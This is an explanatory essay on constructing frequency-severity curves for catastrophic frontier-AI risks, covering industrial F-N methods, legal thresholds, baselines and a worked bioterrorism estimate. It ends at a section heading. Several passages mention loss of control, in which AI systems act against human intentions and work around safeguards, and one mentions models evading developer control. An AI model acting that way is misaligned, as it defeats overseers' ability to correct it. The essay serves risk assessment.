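# Constructing frequency-severity curves for catastrophic risks from frontier AI

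## What a frequency-severity curve shows, and why AI is a hard case

A frequency-severity curve shows how many events per year to expect at or above each level of severity. Engineers and regulators draw these curves for activities that rarely kill anyone but could kill many people at once, such as running a chemical plant or a railway. When severity is the number of deaths in a single event, written N, the graph is called an F-N curve. Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has used F-N curves in setting its limits. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), HSE acknowledged that the method has drawbacks but judged it "a helpful tool if used sensibly".

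Disasters from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day) would also be rare and very large, if they happened at all. They could happen through three main pathways, or chains of steps from an AI capability to mass harm. People could use AI to cause disease outbreaks, people could use it to attack the computer systems that societies depend on, or AI systems could act against human intentions in ways that people can no longer correct (loss of control). None of these has yet killed large numbers of people, so nobody can draw the curve by counting past disasters. An invented industrial case, where every number is available, shows more easily what such a curve would have to contain.

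### Five accidents and their curve

Suppose that a chemical site can have five kinds of accident, each with a fixed death toll and a fixed rate.

| Accident | Deaths | Rate per year | F(N) at that death toll | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fire | 1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 5 years |
| Tanker collision | 3 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 20 years |
| Explosion | 10 | 0.015 | 0.02 | 50 years |
| Toxic release on site | 30 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 200 years |
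| Toxic cloud over the town | 200 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1,000 years |

The fourth column is the F-N curve. F(N), the exceedance frequency, is the expected number of events per year that cause N or more deaths. We calculate it by sorting the accidents by death toll and adding up their rates, starting with the deadliest. Three kinds of accident kill at least ten people, so F(10) = 0.015 + 0.004 + 0.001 = 0.02 per year. The curve is flat between the listed death tolls. For example, F(11) and F(30) are both 0.005, because no accident on the list kills between 11 and 29 people.

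There is a second way to the same numbers. Some accident or other happens at this site 0.2 times a year. Of all accidents, one in ten kills ten or more people. Multiply the two and F(10) is again 0.02. In general

F(N) = rate × P(deaths ≥ N),

where the rate counts all events and the probability comes from the severity distribution, the spread of death tolls given that an event has happened. Insurers know this model as a compound Poisson process: events arrive at random at some average rate, and each one draws its loss from a common distribution. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, take it as their starting point for AI catastrophes. Its attraction there is that an analyst can estimate "how often" and "how bad" separately, without first having a complete list of accidents.

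Adding up F(N) over every N from 1 upward gives the expected number of deaths per year, because an accident that kills 30 people contributes its rate to each of F(1) through F(30), thirty times in all. For the chemical site the sum is 0.2 + (2 × 0.05) + (7 × 0.02) + (20 × 0.005) + (170 × 0.001) = 0.71 deaths per year, the same as multiplying each death toll by its rate and adding. The toxic cloud accounts for one accident in 200 and for 28% of the expected deaths. The reason for drawing the curve is that it distinguishes this site from one with the same average but only single-death accidents, 0.71 of them a year.

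### Frequency, probability and return period

The return period is one divided by the annual frequency, F. If accidents happen independently at a steady rate, a thousand-year accident is as likely the year after one occurs as in any other year. The chance of at least one accident is 1 − e^(−F) in a year and 1 − e^(−FT) over T years. The toxic cloud therefore has about a 5% chance of happening in 50 years of operation, and a 63% chance in a thousand.

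A frequency, unlike a probability, can exceed one. For example, a frequency of two accidents a year corresponds to an 86% chance of at least one accident in the year. For rare events the two are almost equal, since a frequency of 0.001 per year gives an annual probability of 0.0009995. The difference is larger at 0.2 per year, where the probability is 18%. TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, treats the F-N curve as a probability of exceedance, while HSE plots a frequency, so a reader has to check which one each curve uses before comparing them.

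### Slopes and power laws

F-N curves usually have logarithmic axes, on which each equal step multiplies the value by ten. On ordinary axes, the chemical site's curve would start as a spike against the vertical axis and then lie flat along the bottom. The slope is the number of tenfold steps by which frequency changes for each tenfold rise in deaths. In the example, frequency falls twentyfold as deaths rise twentyfold, from 10 to 200, so the slope is −1.

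At a slope of exactly −1, each tenfold range of N adds about the same amount to expected deaths, because each range is ten times wider than the one before but its frequencies are ten times lower. At −1.5, each range adds about a third as much as the one before, so small accidents account for most of the total. At −0.5, each range adds about three times as much as the one before, so the worst events on the graph account for nearly all the expected deaths. This is hard to judge by eye, because expected deaths correspond to the area under the curve on ordinary axes, and logarithmic axes squeeze the part that may matter most into a thin strip at the lower right.

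A straight line on logarithmic axes is a power law, and power laws come with two exponents that are easy to confuse. One belongs to the density p(x), which describes how likely an event is to have a size close to x:

p(x) = C / x^α.

The other belongs to the exceedance probability, the chance of a size of x or more. Adding up (integrating) the density from x to infinity gives

P(size ≥ x) = [C / (α − 1)] × 1 / x^(α−1),

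so the exceedance exponent is α − 1 and the density exponent is one larger. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, illustrates this with a million computer-generated numbers whose density exponent is 2.5. Plotted as a cumulative curve, the same numbers fall along a line with exponent 1.5. Newman prefers the cumulative plot for a practical reason too: a histogram sorts the largest events into bins that hold one or two cases each and the tail dissolves into noise, whereas a cumulative plot needs no bins.

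An F-N curve is an exceedance curve, so its slope on log-log axes is −(α − 1), where α is the density exponent. Suppose that accidents with ten or more deaths happen 0.02 times a year and that their sizes follow a power law with a density exponent of 2. The exceedance exponent is then 1, so accidents with 10,000 or more deaths happen 0.02 / 1,000 times a year, or once in 50,000 years. An analyst who mistakes the published density exponent for the exceedance exponent would divide by a million instead and get once in 50 million years. This understates the frequency by a factor of 1,000, and the error grows by another factor of ten with each further tenfold increase in deaths.

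A power law also needs a minimum size, because its density goes to infinity as size approaches zero (*Power-law distributions in empirical data*, 2007). The same paper tested many data sets that researchers had described as power laws and found that several could not reasonably count as such, so a straight stretch on a log-log graph is weak evidence that the line continues.

### Criterion lines and "as low as reasonably practicable"

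A criterion line is a limit that a regulator sets on an F-N graph. Risks above it count as intolerable or need special justification. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) describes the usual straight line by its height L at N = 1 and its steepness s, so that the permitted frequency is L / N^s. An activity passes if its curve stays on or below the line at every N.

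Two invented limit lines give different results for the chemical site. The first starts at 0.3 accidents per year and has a slope of −1, and the site's curve stays below it everywhere. The second starts higher, at 1 per year, but has a slope of −1.5. The site passes at 1, 3, 10 and 30 deaths but fails at 200, where the limit is about 0.00035 accidents a year and the site has 0.001. A line steeper than −1 reflects a special aversion to large accidents, because it counts one accident with a hundred deaths as worse than a hundred accidents with one death each, and no calculation can settle whether that aversion is right.

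An operator in Britain still has duties after passing. HSE divides risks into three regions, which are unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. People put up with a tolerable risk for the sake of its benefits, provided that the operator keeps it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The operator weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it, and may decline a safety measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the reduction. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously is not. The test deliberately favors safety, so a measure can be compulsory even if its costs exceed its benefits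 in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

Some AI risk researchers want limits of the same form. For example, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines such limits by the likelihood and severity of harm.

### What is different about AI

Industry builds its curves from records of past failures. HSE's *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves*, for example, uses fatal rail, road and air accidents from 1967 to 2001. For accidents too rare to appear in the records, industry uses event trees, which map the possible sequences of events after an initial failure and multiply the probabilities along each sequence. Much less information is available for AI.

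There is no mass-casualty event to count within the three pathways. That qualifier matters because OpenAI faces 30 lawsuits over its alleged role in the Tumbler Ridge school massacre, according to Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (2026). The AI Incident Database, a public register, holds over 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). But the industry still talks about a large AI-driven attack or outbreak as a future event. In October 2026, executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately preparing for the backlash that would follow one, and insiders thought a major AI-driven cyberattack could come within six to twelve months, according to Anadolu Agency's *AI firms prepare for backlash over potential catastrophic event*, which relays a report by Axios.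 That forecast comes from people with a stake in the matter and doesn't include an estimate of deaths.

The absence of catastrophes so far is also weaker evidence of low risk than it may seem. Even if catastrophes occurred at a constant average rate of 0.75 per year, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in four years. The four years since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 therefore rule out little except very high rates, and they provide no information about the severity distribution in the catastrophic range. Carpenter and colleagues see a deeper problem in that many of the possible harms have never been imagined, let alone observed. If the estimates for the listed catastrophes are right, leaving others out can only make the F-N curve too low, because F(N) is a sum over kinds of catastrophe and each missing kind would raise it at every N up to its own death toll.

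Adversaries also make AI risks hard to estimate. Event trees rely on fairly stable failure rates, like that of a corroded valve, which fails at much the same rate whatever the operator has planned for the valve next to it. Attackers who meet a safeguard look for a way around it, so its success rate in a test may not hold for long once people have a reason to defeat it. Carpenter and colleagues raise this problem in discussing a RAND study in which teams playing malicious groups planned a biological attack. Access to a language model made little appreciable difference to their plans, but the exercise couldn't show whether the same teams would later have come up with something deadlier or found another use for the model. Loss of control may pose a worse version of this problem if the AI system itself works around the safeguard.

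The hazard also changes within months. Thirty-five years of transport accidents can go into one curve because trains in 2001 still roughly resembled trains in 1967. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) concludes that AI risk models need continual updating as new evaluations and incidents come in. An annual frequency for AI therefore means little without a date. An event with a rate of 0.01 per year today has a return period of 100 years, but if that rate kept doubling every six months, one should expect about seven such events in the next five years.

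The last difference is the length of the horizontal axis. The specimen graph in Evans and Høj's note ends at 1,000 deaths. For AI the axis has to extend to the whole human population, a little over eight billion people, which adds almost seven tenfold steps. It has to go that far because the risks under discussion include human extinction. A 2023 statement asked the world to take the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics or nuclear war, and its hundreds of signatories included researchers and the leaders of major American AI companies, according to AFP's *Doomsday tech* (2026). Over this range, small disagreements about the slope lead to large differences in estimated frequency. Two analysts who agree on the frequency of thousand-death events, but put the slope at −0.8 and −1.2, differ by a factor of nearly 600 at eight billion deaths. If the slope is −1 or shallower, expected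 deaths also keep growing all the way to the right-hand edge, so the average depends heavily on the least understood part of the curve.

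## Deciding what the curve counts: events, harms, causes and period

Two analysts who agree on every fact about AI can still draw very different frequency-severity curves if they count different things. Standard risk management decides what to count before estimating anything. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows the international standard ISO 31000 in setting scope and acceptance criteria before analysing likelihood. The order matters because someone who has already seen the numbers can choose the definition that gives the most favourable result.

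### A single incident or a year's total

An F-N curve normally counts single incidents, but it can instead add up all the harm in a year and plot how often the total reaches a given level. Suppose that AI contributes to an average of 20 small incidents a year, each killing four people, and to one outbreak per century that kills 5,000. On the single-incident curve, F(50) is 0.01 per year, since only the outbreak kills that many people. But the annual total reaches 50 deaths in about 96% of years. At 5,000 deaths, the two curves nearly coincide at about 0.01 per year.

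The choice of what to count matters most for cybercrime, where small losses are very common. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, or about $19,000 per complaint. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in harm from cyberattacks. They compare this with the $1 billion that California law uses to define a catastrophe, although the law requires that amount from a single incident. About 73% of their total comes from phishing, business email fraud and ordinary malware, and they acknowledge that most of these events would individually fall far below $1 billion. Their inputs are mostly their own assumptions, but even with exact inputs they would still be comparing an annual total with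 a threshold for one incident.

An analyst who counts single incidents also needs a rule for where one incident ends. A piece of malware that shuts down 500 hospitals could be one incident or 500. Splitting an incident into k equal parts multiplies its frequency by k and divides its severity by k. This leaves expected deaths unchanged but can change whether the risk passes a limit line. Taken alone, the toxic cloud from the chemical site (200 deaths, 0.001 times a year) fails the steeper of the two invented limit lines, which allows 0.00035 a year for 200 deaths. Logged as ten incidents with 20 deaths each, it would pass, because its frequency would be 0.01 a year and the limit for 20 deaths is 0.011. A sensible rule is to treat all harm that follows from one release, one attack campaign or one failure of control as a single incident, however long the deaths take to occur.

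### Deaths, injuries or money

Lawmakers and companies have already picked some points on the severity axis. California's SB 53, as enacted, concerns risks that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). An earlier version set the casualty threshold at more than 100 deaths, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

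New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text has the same two figures as SB 53 and excludes falls in share value (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Neither law's list of definitions explains what a "single incident" is.

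OpenAI uses two definitions. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with the law, sets the threshold at more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own policy for the most serious risks, sets a much higher threshold, defining "severe harm" as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting this policy in August 2026. The 2025 version was still in use on September 1, when OpenAI classified its Astra model under it in *Path to Astra*.

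For comparison, Britain's National Risk Register classes an event as "catastrophic" only if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers.

| Text | People | Money | Money ÷ people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, earlier version | Over 100 deaths | $1 billion | $10 million |
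| SB 53 and RAISE Act, final | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries | Over $1 billion, property | $20 million |
| OpenAI, legal framework | Over 50 deaths | $1 billion, property | $20 million |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars, economic | Roughly $100 million |
| UK National Risk Register | Over 1,000 deaths | Tens of billions of pounds, economic | £10 million or more |

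These thresholds specify only severity, so on an F-N graph 50 deaths is a vertical line. SB 53 and the RAISE Act refer to a "foreseeable and material risk" without defining how likely a material risk is, and OpenAI's policy calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm. If one developer expected such an event every 20 years and another every 20,000 years, none of these texts would provide a number for deciding which frequency is too high. A criterion line would provide one, as would a risk threshold of the kind that Koessler and colleagues propose.

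The last column of the table is the exchange rate at which the two triggers in each text would be equally severe. Nobody adopted these figures as prices for a life, but an analyst who wants to plot deaths and money on one axis has to set a price. The usual choice is the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Anterola and colleagues use the US Department of Transportation's value to link dollars to deaths, but they measure biological harm in casualties to avoid adding a contestable number.

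The dollar value assigned to a death can greatly change an event's position on the severity axis. A $5 billion outage that kills nobody is equivalent to 500 deaths at $10 million each, 250 at $20 million and 50 at $100 million. On a curve with a slope of −1, a tenfold shift along the severity axis changes the frequency at any given N by a factor of ten. Converting between dollars and deaths also hides how the harm is distributed. A loss of $50 for each of 100 million people totals $5 billion, but hardly any of them would consider it comparable to 500 deaths. A value derived from small personal risks also offers little guidance on how to value the loss of a tenth of a country's population.

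Injuries cause a similar problem in the other direction. An attack that kills five people and seriously injures 60 exceeds the SB 53 threshold, but appears at N = 5 on an F-N curve, which counts only deaths. The type of financial loss matters too, since an outage could cause great economic damage by stopping trade while destroying little property.

### Which events to attribute to AI

A curve can count all events, only those in which AI played a part, or marginal risk, which is the difference that AI makes. Suppose that biological attacks with at least 1,000 deaths would happen 0.010 times a year without AI and 0.013 times a year with it. Suppose also that attackers use AI in most of these attacks, 0.008 a year, much as they would use a search engine. Then F(1,000) is 0.013 for all attacks, 0.008 for attacks in which AI played a part, and 0.003 for marginal risk. The second count is larger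 than the third because 0.005 of the AI-assisted attacks per year would have happened anyway.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act come closest to the second count but are narrower. They require the model to contribute materially by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Read literally, this excludes a cyberattack that human criminals direct throughout, however much an AI model helped them.

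Marginal risk is the right quantity for judging what AI has changed, but it behaves oddly as a curve. Anterola and colleagues subtract expected annual harm without AI from expected annual harm with it, which gives a single number per pathway. A curve requires the subtraction at every N:

ΔF(N) = F(N) with AI − F(N) without AI.

An ordinary F-N curve can only fall or stay level as N grows, but ΔF(N) can rise, and it can be negative. If AI helps defenders stop many small attacks and helps a few attackers carry out very large ones, ΔF(10) might be −0.01 while ΔF(1,000) is +0.003. Logarithmic axes can't show negative values, so it is better to draw the curves with and without AI separately to show the gap. Loss of control is simpler because it cannot happen without AI, so all of its risk is marginal against that baseline.

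### Choosing the baseline

Developers use several baselines, and "without AI" is only one of them. Most of the examples below come from the Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 survey. The Google DeepMind entry, which concerns cyberattacks, comes from Anterola and colleagues.

| Developer | What it compares a new model with |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tools available in 2021, without frontier AI |
| Anthropic | A fixed 2023 baseline, for risk before safeguards |
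| Google DeepMind | The situation without generative AI |
| Microsoft | Tools and information available now, including models that anyone can download |
| Meta | Existing tools and resources, including other frontier models |
| Amazon | Other public research and existing tools |

The first three baselines are fixed, and the last three rise as AI improves. Even within one company, the fixed baselines differ. OpenAI, for example, measures AI that speeds up AI research against its own researchers' 2024 level. Anthropic has rewritten its policy since the survey.

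The main objection to a moving baseline is what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose that the rate of catastrophic attacks starts at 0.010 a year and that each new model raises it by 10% over what existing models already allow. A developer who accepts any increase of up to 10% will approve every release, and after ten releases the rate will be 0.026 a year, more than two and a half times the original. If the limit were instead 50% above a fixed baseline of 0.010, the fifth release would exceed it. One reckless developer can also raise a moving baseline for every other developer.

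However, a fixed baseline can penalize a careful developer for risks that others have already created, even though holding back a model that adds nothing to those risks protects nobody. The world also changes for reasons unrelated to AI, so the tools of 2021 become a less realistic comparison every year. OpenAI's policy is meant to combine the two approaches. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if doing so does not meaningfully raise overall risk, the company announces the change, and its safeguards remain stricter than the other developer's.

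SB 53 and the RAISE Act settle part of the question differently by excluding the risk from information that is publicly available in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't excuse a model's answer on the grounds that a rival's model gives the same one. The baseline of publicly available information could still grow if people posted enough AI-written material on ordinary websites.

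The fixed baseline is better for a curve of the world's risk, because such a curve should show creep. The moving baseline measures only what would change if one developer withheld one model.

### One model, one developer or the world

The answers to that narrower question don't add up to the world's risk. Suppose the attack rate is 0.010 a year when neither of two similar models is available, and 0.013 when one or both are, because an attacker needs only one. Each model adds nothing if the other is already available, but together they add 0.003. Two honest developers could therefore each publish a marginal curve of zero while the world's curve rose by 30%. If each instead measured its model against a world with neither, both would report 0.003, and the sum would be twice the true increase.

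A curve for a single model also has to specify who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply a model's expected harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for access through a public interface, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for a model that anyone can download and modify. To bring their $68 billion estimate down to $1 billion, restrictions would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. They present this percentage as a target for auditors to check, and have no evidence that any existing restriction achieves it.

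### Per year, per release or per deployment

Industrial curves show frequency per year, but AI developers make decisions release by release. The two laws tie reporting to both releases and fixed periods. They require large developers to publish a risk summary with each new or substantially modified model, and to report on the risks of internal use every three months by default.

Converting between yearly and per-release frequencies requires knowing how long each release stays in service. If whichever model is current carries a risk of 0.004 catastrophes a year and each model stays in service for 12 months, the expected number per release is 0.004. If the developer starts replacing the model every three months, the number falls to 0.001. The developer would then meet a limit of 0.002 per release that it previously exceeded, although the yearly risk is unchanged. A model that anyone can download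 has no definite service life, because the developer can't withdraw the copies.

Deployments are a finer unit than releases. OpenAI's policy treats a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), as a new deployment that may need its own assessment. This unit suits decisions about access, but it can lead to double counting in a curve of total risk, because an attacker might have used the same model through either deployment.

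### One incident under three definitions

Suppose a criminal group directs an AI model throughout an attack on a company whose software many hospitals rely on. Forty patients die, 30 suffer serious injuries and the economic loss is $6 billion. Such incidents happen 0.05 times a year, and would happen 0.03 times a year if criminals had only the tools of 2021.

| Definition | Severity | Frequency added to the curve |
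|---|---|---|
| Deaths in single incidents involving AI | 40 | 0.05 per year |
| Catastrophic incident under SB 53 | 70 deaths and serious injuries | None |
| Marginal risk, with money converted at $10 million per death | 640 | 0.02 per year |

Under the first definition, the incident raises the curve at every N up to 40, but not at 50. The second definition excludes it because humans directed the attack, although its 70 casualties make it severe enough to count. Had the model acted alone, the incident would have added 0.05. The third definition leaves out injuries and treats the financial losses as equivalent to 600 deaths, which brings the total severity to 640 when added to the 40 actual deaths. This is sixteen times the severity under the first definition, at less than half the frequency. If each death were valued at $100 million, the total severity would be 100.

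Industrial criterion lines count deaths in single accidents, so a curve in any other unit would need a rescaled line. The curve could show the expected number of incidents worldwide in 2027 that each kill N or more people through biological attack, cyberattack or loss of control. This definition would suit the industrial lines and leave little room for the disagreements above. The analyst would draw the curve twice, once for the AI systems that people will have in 2027 and once for the tools available in 2021.

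## Estimating the biological pathway

An analyst can build much of the biological curve from published estimates. The most detailed are in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organization GovAI. The report estimates how often a lone attacker or very small group will use an engineered virus to start an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. Its estimates exclude states, larger terrorist groups, laboratory accidents and agents that don't spread from person to person, so they cover only part of the pathway.

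### Six parameters

Righetti multiplies six numbers. Four of them differ between groups of people, and AI changes two of those four. In the table, arrows point from the value without AI help to the value with it.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make a virus in a working laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
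| Share of those who would succeed outside ideal conditions, undetected | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Successful attacks per year (product) | 0.0059 → 0.0117 | 0.0016 → 0.0343 | 0.0003 → 0.0104 |

**Number of actors.** The estimates of how many actors there are rank among the most reliable inputs. Righetti started from US degree statistics, removed people who could not afford the equipment, and scaled the result up to a global figure.

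Experts disagree strongly about the chance of technical success. In one earlier exercise, they gave highly skilled people a 55–75% chance and novices 0–5%, while a later survey implied about 11% for biology PhDs and 1% for science graduates. Success also depends heavily on persistence. Righetti estimates that of the people willing to spend a month on such a project, about a third would continue for three months and only 8% for a year. Novices who succeed today would mostly be the few who keep going, so to add many more successes, AI would have to speed up the work of the many who now give up within three to six months.

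**Evasion.** An attacker also has to work undetected outside a proper laboratory. Righetti compared several kinds of terrorist plot. In one database, 263 of 581 attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons succeeded, but only 10 of 48 attempts by individuals to obtain biological agents did. Righetti then raised the estimated success rates, because people who can do the laboratory work are probably more capable than the average plotter. The report's summary tables label these percentages as the share of attackers who would be caught, but they produce Righetti's totals only when treated as success rates.

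The attempt rate is the weakest input. An attempt means at least a month of effort in a given year. Past cases gave a rate of about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates per year, and a comparison with plots against US presidents gave about 0.1. Righetti settled on 0.03, with a 90% range from 0.003 to 0.3. If the attempt rates for all three groups are ten times too high, the whole curve is also ten times too high.

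Righetti estimates a 20% chance that a successful release becomes an epidemic. This estimate comes from three judgments of 40%, 50% and 80%, which multiply to 16% rather than 20%.

Righetti estimates that an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people on average, with a 90% range from 100,000 to 10 million. These figures come from the history of natural epidemics, since no deliberate epidemic has occurred.

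Without AI help, the table's bottom row adds up to 0.0077 successful attacks a year, or one every 130 years. Multiplying that rate by 20% gives 0.0015 epidemics a year, which matches Righetti's result of 0.15%. Biology PhDs account for about three quarters of the total, although science graduates outnumber them by more than 100 to one.

### How AI changes the estimate

The figures with AI help depend on two capability thresholds. The first is met if a trial shows that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. The second is met if a panel of national security judges rates AI's help with planning as satisfactory. Righetti leaves the evasion figures unchanged despite this planning help, reasoning that the people who get that far would be less exceptional than those who do so without AI.

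The bottom row now adds up to 0.056 attacks a year, and the epidemic rate is 1.1%, close to Righetti's 1.05%. Science graduates account for about 60% of the new total and biology PhDs for about 20%.

Nearly half of the increase comes from Righetti's assumption that more people will try once they expect to succeed. If attempt rates stayed the same, the result would be 0.68%. The assumption is a reasonable guess about motivation, but no laboratory trial can test it, so an analyst should report the result with and without it.

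Righetti also ran simulations that drew each input from its range. The 90% range for the annual chance of an epidemic was 0.02–1.4% without AI help and 0.15–13% with it. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record) then made their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% a year without AI help and 0.6% with it. They had read a draft containing Righetti's numbers, which probably pulled their answers closer together, but some of their 90% ranges for the same input still did not overlap.

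### From the model to an F-N curve

Righetti estimates annual probabilities and expected deaths without constructing an F-N curve, but the model contains all the inputs for one. Its probabilities are low enough to use as frequencies, so the only remaining step is to turn the range of deaths into a severity distribution.

A lognormal distribution is a natural choice, because it is a bell curve on a logarithmic axis and Righetti used it for this parameter. If 5% of epidemics kill fewer than 100,000 people and 5% kill more than 10 million, the median is the geometric midpoint, √(100,000 × 10,000,000) = 1 million. The standard deviation of the natural logarithm is ln(10) / 1.645 = 1.40, since the 95th percentile of a bell curve is 1.645 standard deviations above the middle. The curve is then

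F(N) = f × [1 − Φ(ln(N / 1,000,000) / 1.40)],

where f is the number of epidemics per year and Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve.

| Deaths, N | Share of epidemics with N or more deaths | F(N) without AI help | F(N) with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻² |
| 100,000 | 95% | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻² |
| 1 million | 50% | 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.3 × 10⁻³ |
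| 10 million | 5% | 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100 million | 0.05% | 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

An epidemic with at least 10 million deaths thus has a return period of about 13,000 years without AI help and 1,900 years with it. The curve with AI help is seven times as high at every death toll, because in this scenario AI makes epidemics more frequent but no deadlier.

For a 2027 curve, the column without AI help can represent 2021 tools, although the comparison group in Righetti's threshold trial may use AI models from 2023. The column with AI help applies only if AI systems have crossed both thresholds by 2027.

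The curve is nearly flat on the left and gets steeper toward the right. Its average slope is −0.3 between 100,000 and 1 million deaths, −1 between 1 million and 10 million, and −2 between 10 million and 100 million. The steepness above 10 million deaths comes almost entirely from the choice of a lognormal. If the slope stayed at −1 in that range, F(100 million) would be ten times higher. The curve is too low below 10,000 deaths because the model doesn't count the four in five releases that fail to become epidemics, some of which would still kill people.

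Righetti also considers AI or other tools that help attackers find more dangerous viruses. The annual probability rises only slightly further, to 1.3%, but the range of deaths extends to 100 million. The same kind of fit puts F(10 million) at 3.8 × 10⁻³, about 50 times the value without AI help. This estimate is probably too high, because the fitted average is 29 million deaths, compared with Righetti's 10 million. Still, an AI capability that increases severity can raise F far more at high death tolls than one that only adds attacks.

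### What the range of deaths means

The calculation above treats the range of 100,000 to 10 million deaths as variation between attacks. The range could also represent uncertainty about the average number of deaths per attack. Righetti's report supports both readings. Its list of distributions calls the parameter "Average Epidemic Severity", while its instructions to reviewers present a similar range as the possible outcomes of one attack.

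The two readings lead to different curves. Suppose the range describes an unknown average, and individual epidemics vary around that average with the same spread. Averaged over the possible averages, the share of epidemics with at least a million deaths falls from 50% to 31%. The share with at least 10 million hardly changes, but the share with at least 100 million rises from 0.05% to 0.24%. The first reading is simpler and fits the report's worked examples, so it is a reasonable default up to about 10 million deaths, but neither reading is very reliable beyond that.

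Righetti's estimates of expected deaths need similar care. The report gives 2,000 a year without AI help and 14,000 with it. Multiplying 0.0015 epidemics a year by a mean of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic gives 3,750, nearly twice the reported 2,000. The figures differ because 2,000 is the median of the simulations, and a few very bad outcomes pull the mean well above the median. The median of a product of independent lognormal quantities is the product of their medians, here 0.0015 × 1 million = 1,500, which is much closer to the reported figure. The area under the F-N curve is a mean, about 4,000 deaths a year, and would be larger if one also averaged over the uncertainty in the rate.

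In the fitted curve, the 5% of epidemics that kill more than 10 million people contribute 40% of expected deaths. Righetti shows in the instructions to reviewers that cutting off a distribution like this at 10 million deaths lowers its average from 2.7 million to 1.7 million.

### Asking forecasters directly

One can also ask people to estimate the final probability directly instead of multiplying parameters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a written test about troubleshooting experiments.

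These are direct estimates of a single point on the curve, F(100,000). The corresponding values from Righetti's model are 0.14% and 1.0%. Righetti suggests that the gap may partly reflect laboratory accidents, which are included in the survey but not in the model. The agreement is encouraging, but the sources are not independent, because Righetti used the survey's answers for several parameters and recruited the five superforecasters from the survey's best respondents.

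Most participants expected AI to reach the virologists' level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. Taken literally, the survey therefore puts the risk at 1.5%, not 0.3%. However, the respondents may have expected an AI that could pass the test to be much more useful in a laboratory than o3 turned out to be. If so, the early pass is evidence that the test is a weaker measure of laboratory usefulness than they assumed, as well as evidence of higher risk.

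Another of the survey's answers suggests caution. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus. This is lower than the estimate for AI doing well on a written test, and it is hard to see why. With safeguards, the median fell to 0.4%, assuming that AI companies prevented users from bypassing their models' restrictions and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

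### The Active Site trial

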